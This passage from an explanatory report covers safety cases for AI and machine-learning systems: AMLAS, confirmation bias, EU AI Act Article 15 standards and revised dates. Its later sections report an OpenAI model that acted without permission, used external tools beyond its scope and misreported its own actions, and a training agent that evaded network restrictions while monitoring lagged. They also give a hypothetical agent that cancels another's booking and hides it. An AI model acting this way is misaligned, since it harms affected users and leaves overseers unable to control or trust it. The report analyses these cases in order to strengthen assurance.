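The most complete public example is *Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (2023), which resembles the forklift case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for a car's emergency brake, and published both the software and the safety case. They found AMLAS's guidance high-level and had to work out the details themselves. The car existed only in a simulator, and they deliberately kept its operational design domain minimal. The paper shows that a team can complete AMLAS for a pedestrian detector, but it provides no data on whether systems with such a safety case injure fewer people.

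### Confirmation bias in safety cases

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson made this criticism of safety cases in 2011. She wanted engineers to spend their effort looking for ways the system could be dangerous.

Her concern has a precedent. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that this work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

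Supporters of safety cases reply, reasonably, that a good case makes doubts visible and gives an independent reviewer something specific to challenge. In the forklift's table, for example, listing the doubt about falling loads shows what evidence is missing. But the Nimrod case also had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave found that it had failed to do its job properly. An independent reviewer is of little use without both the time to examine the case and the willingness to say no.

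Few studies have tested the dispute empirically. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and found logical fallacies in them, so flawed reasoning gets into finished cases. In 2017, the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for quantifying confidence in a case. They showed that these methods can give implausible results, and noted that proponents usually offer an illustrative example instead of a controlled experiment. Neither study measured whether recording doubts reduces bias, so the reply rests mostly on plausibility.

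A company can run a small test, much as Chen planted defects in graders to see whether a set of checks would catch them. It could put 20 known flaws into copies of old cases and give the copies to its reviewers. If they find only 12, they have probably missed many real flaws as well. The company could also give a list of doubts to only some of the reviewers and compare the two groups, which would address the disputed question directly.

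### Article 15 and harmonised standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how this was measured. The system must be as resilient as possible to faults and errors, which back-up or fail-safe plans can help achieve. It must also resist attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. If the system keeps learning in service, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

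The article contains no figures, so a provider has to justify calling its own miss rate "appropriate". An assurance case is a natural place to do so.

Harmonised standards should eventually supply more detail. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write them at the request of the European Commission, which reviews each finished standard and decides whether to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, so an authority that disagrees has to prove the system breaks the law. The presumption covers only the requirements the standard covers, as the Commission notes in its request to the two bodies.

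So far, this helps little with Article 15. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (July 2026) announced the first standard written to support the Act, and the Official Journal cited the standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, so a supplier that follows it gains no presumption that its model is accurate or robust. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, describes the other standards as still in development.

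CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 and was still a draft in July.

prEN 18229-2 is more confusing because its subject has changed. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, describes the draft as covering accuracy and robustness, with a comment period that ended in January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it under "Transparency". The German entry, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, combines the old title with a summary about transparency.

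Accuracy now has its own part, prEN 18229-4. DIN lists both this part and prEN 18229-5, on robustness, as projects begun on 4 August 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the accuracy part will contain requirements and guidance for any sector. Suppliers whose documents still name prEN 18229-2 as the future accuracy standard should correct them.

The European Parliament notes that CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the measures they adopted that October. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that received a positive result at the comment stage could skip the final vote. Comments on that draft would then wait for the next version. This saves time, but the first edition may contain faults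 that reviewers have already pointed out. The two bodies were aiming for the end of 2026, which looks very ambitious for parts that DIN lists as starting in August.

### When the high-risk rules apply

The missing standards are one reason why the European Union postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 15. The amending regulation of 8 July 2026 gives these dates:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
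|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

For the forklift, corresponding requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation instead.

A supplier that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling others of the same type without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design after that date. A supplier of recruitment software could therefore start selling a product in November 2027 and avoid the high-risk requirements for years by forgoing significant design improvements. Manufacturers of medical devices already have a similar reason to leave their models unchanged.

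### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably keep to its authorised tasks. The company had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, but said on 28 September that it had not met safety and alignment standards, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for telling users what work it had done.

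The details come from a Wall Street Journal article that other outlets repeated. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and turned to external tools or services even when this could be unsafe. The Journal also reported that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than the previous one, including inaccurate accounts of its own actions. The coverage doesn't give failure rates, the number of tests or a definition of the bar for release, so outsiders can't judge how common the failures behind the decision were.

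The same model had improved at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. The warehouse's delivery agent could face the same trade-off. If a customer wants to move a delivery to Friday and every loading bay is taken, a persistent agent might cancel someone else's booking to make room, then report only that the delivery has moved. A test that checks only whether the delivery was moved to Friday would count this as a success. The agent's assurance case needs separate claims that it completes tasks, stays within its permissions and reports its actions correctly, and a high score on the first can't make up for a low score on the others.

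As with updates to the forklift's detector, comparing a new version with only the previous one would be too weak a test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra's released predecessor, more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

OpenAI intends to find the cause of the decline and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends. The company gave no new release date when it confirmed the decision, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which cites Reuters.

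### Safety cases for training

A release decision comes too late to prevent harm during training. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to work offline in one of OpenAI's training runs got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours, according to Mint. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other tool use for its most capable models. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the pause and the cancelled release were separate decisions.

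That month OpenAI also published a proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

A case for training is harder to write than one for a finished product because the model keeps changing, and last week's test results may no longer apply. The case therefore has to rely more on the safeguards around the model. The case for the September run might have claimed that the agent couldn't reach the internet and that staff would stop the run within ten minutes of an alarm. Both claims would have been false. The alarm worked, but staff missed the ten-minute limit by more than two hours. They could have tested both claims beforehand by trying to reach an outside server from inside the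 run and by setting off an unannounced alarm.
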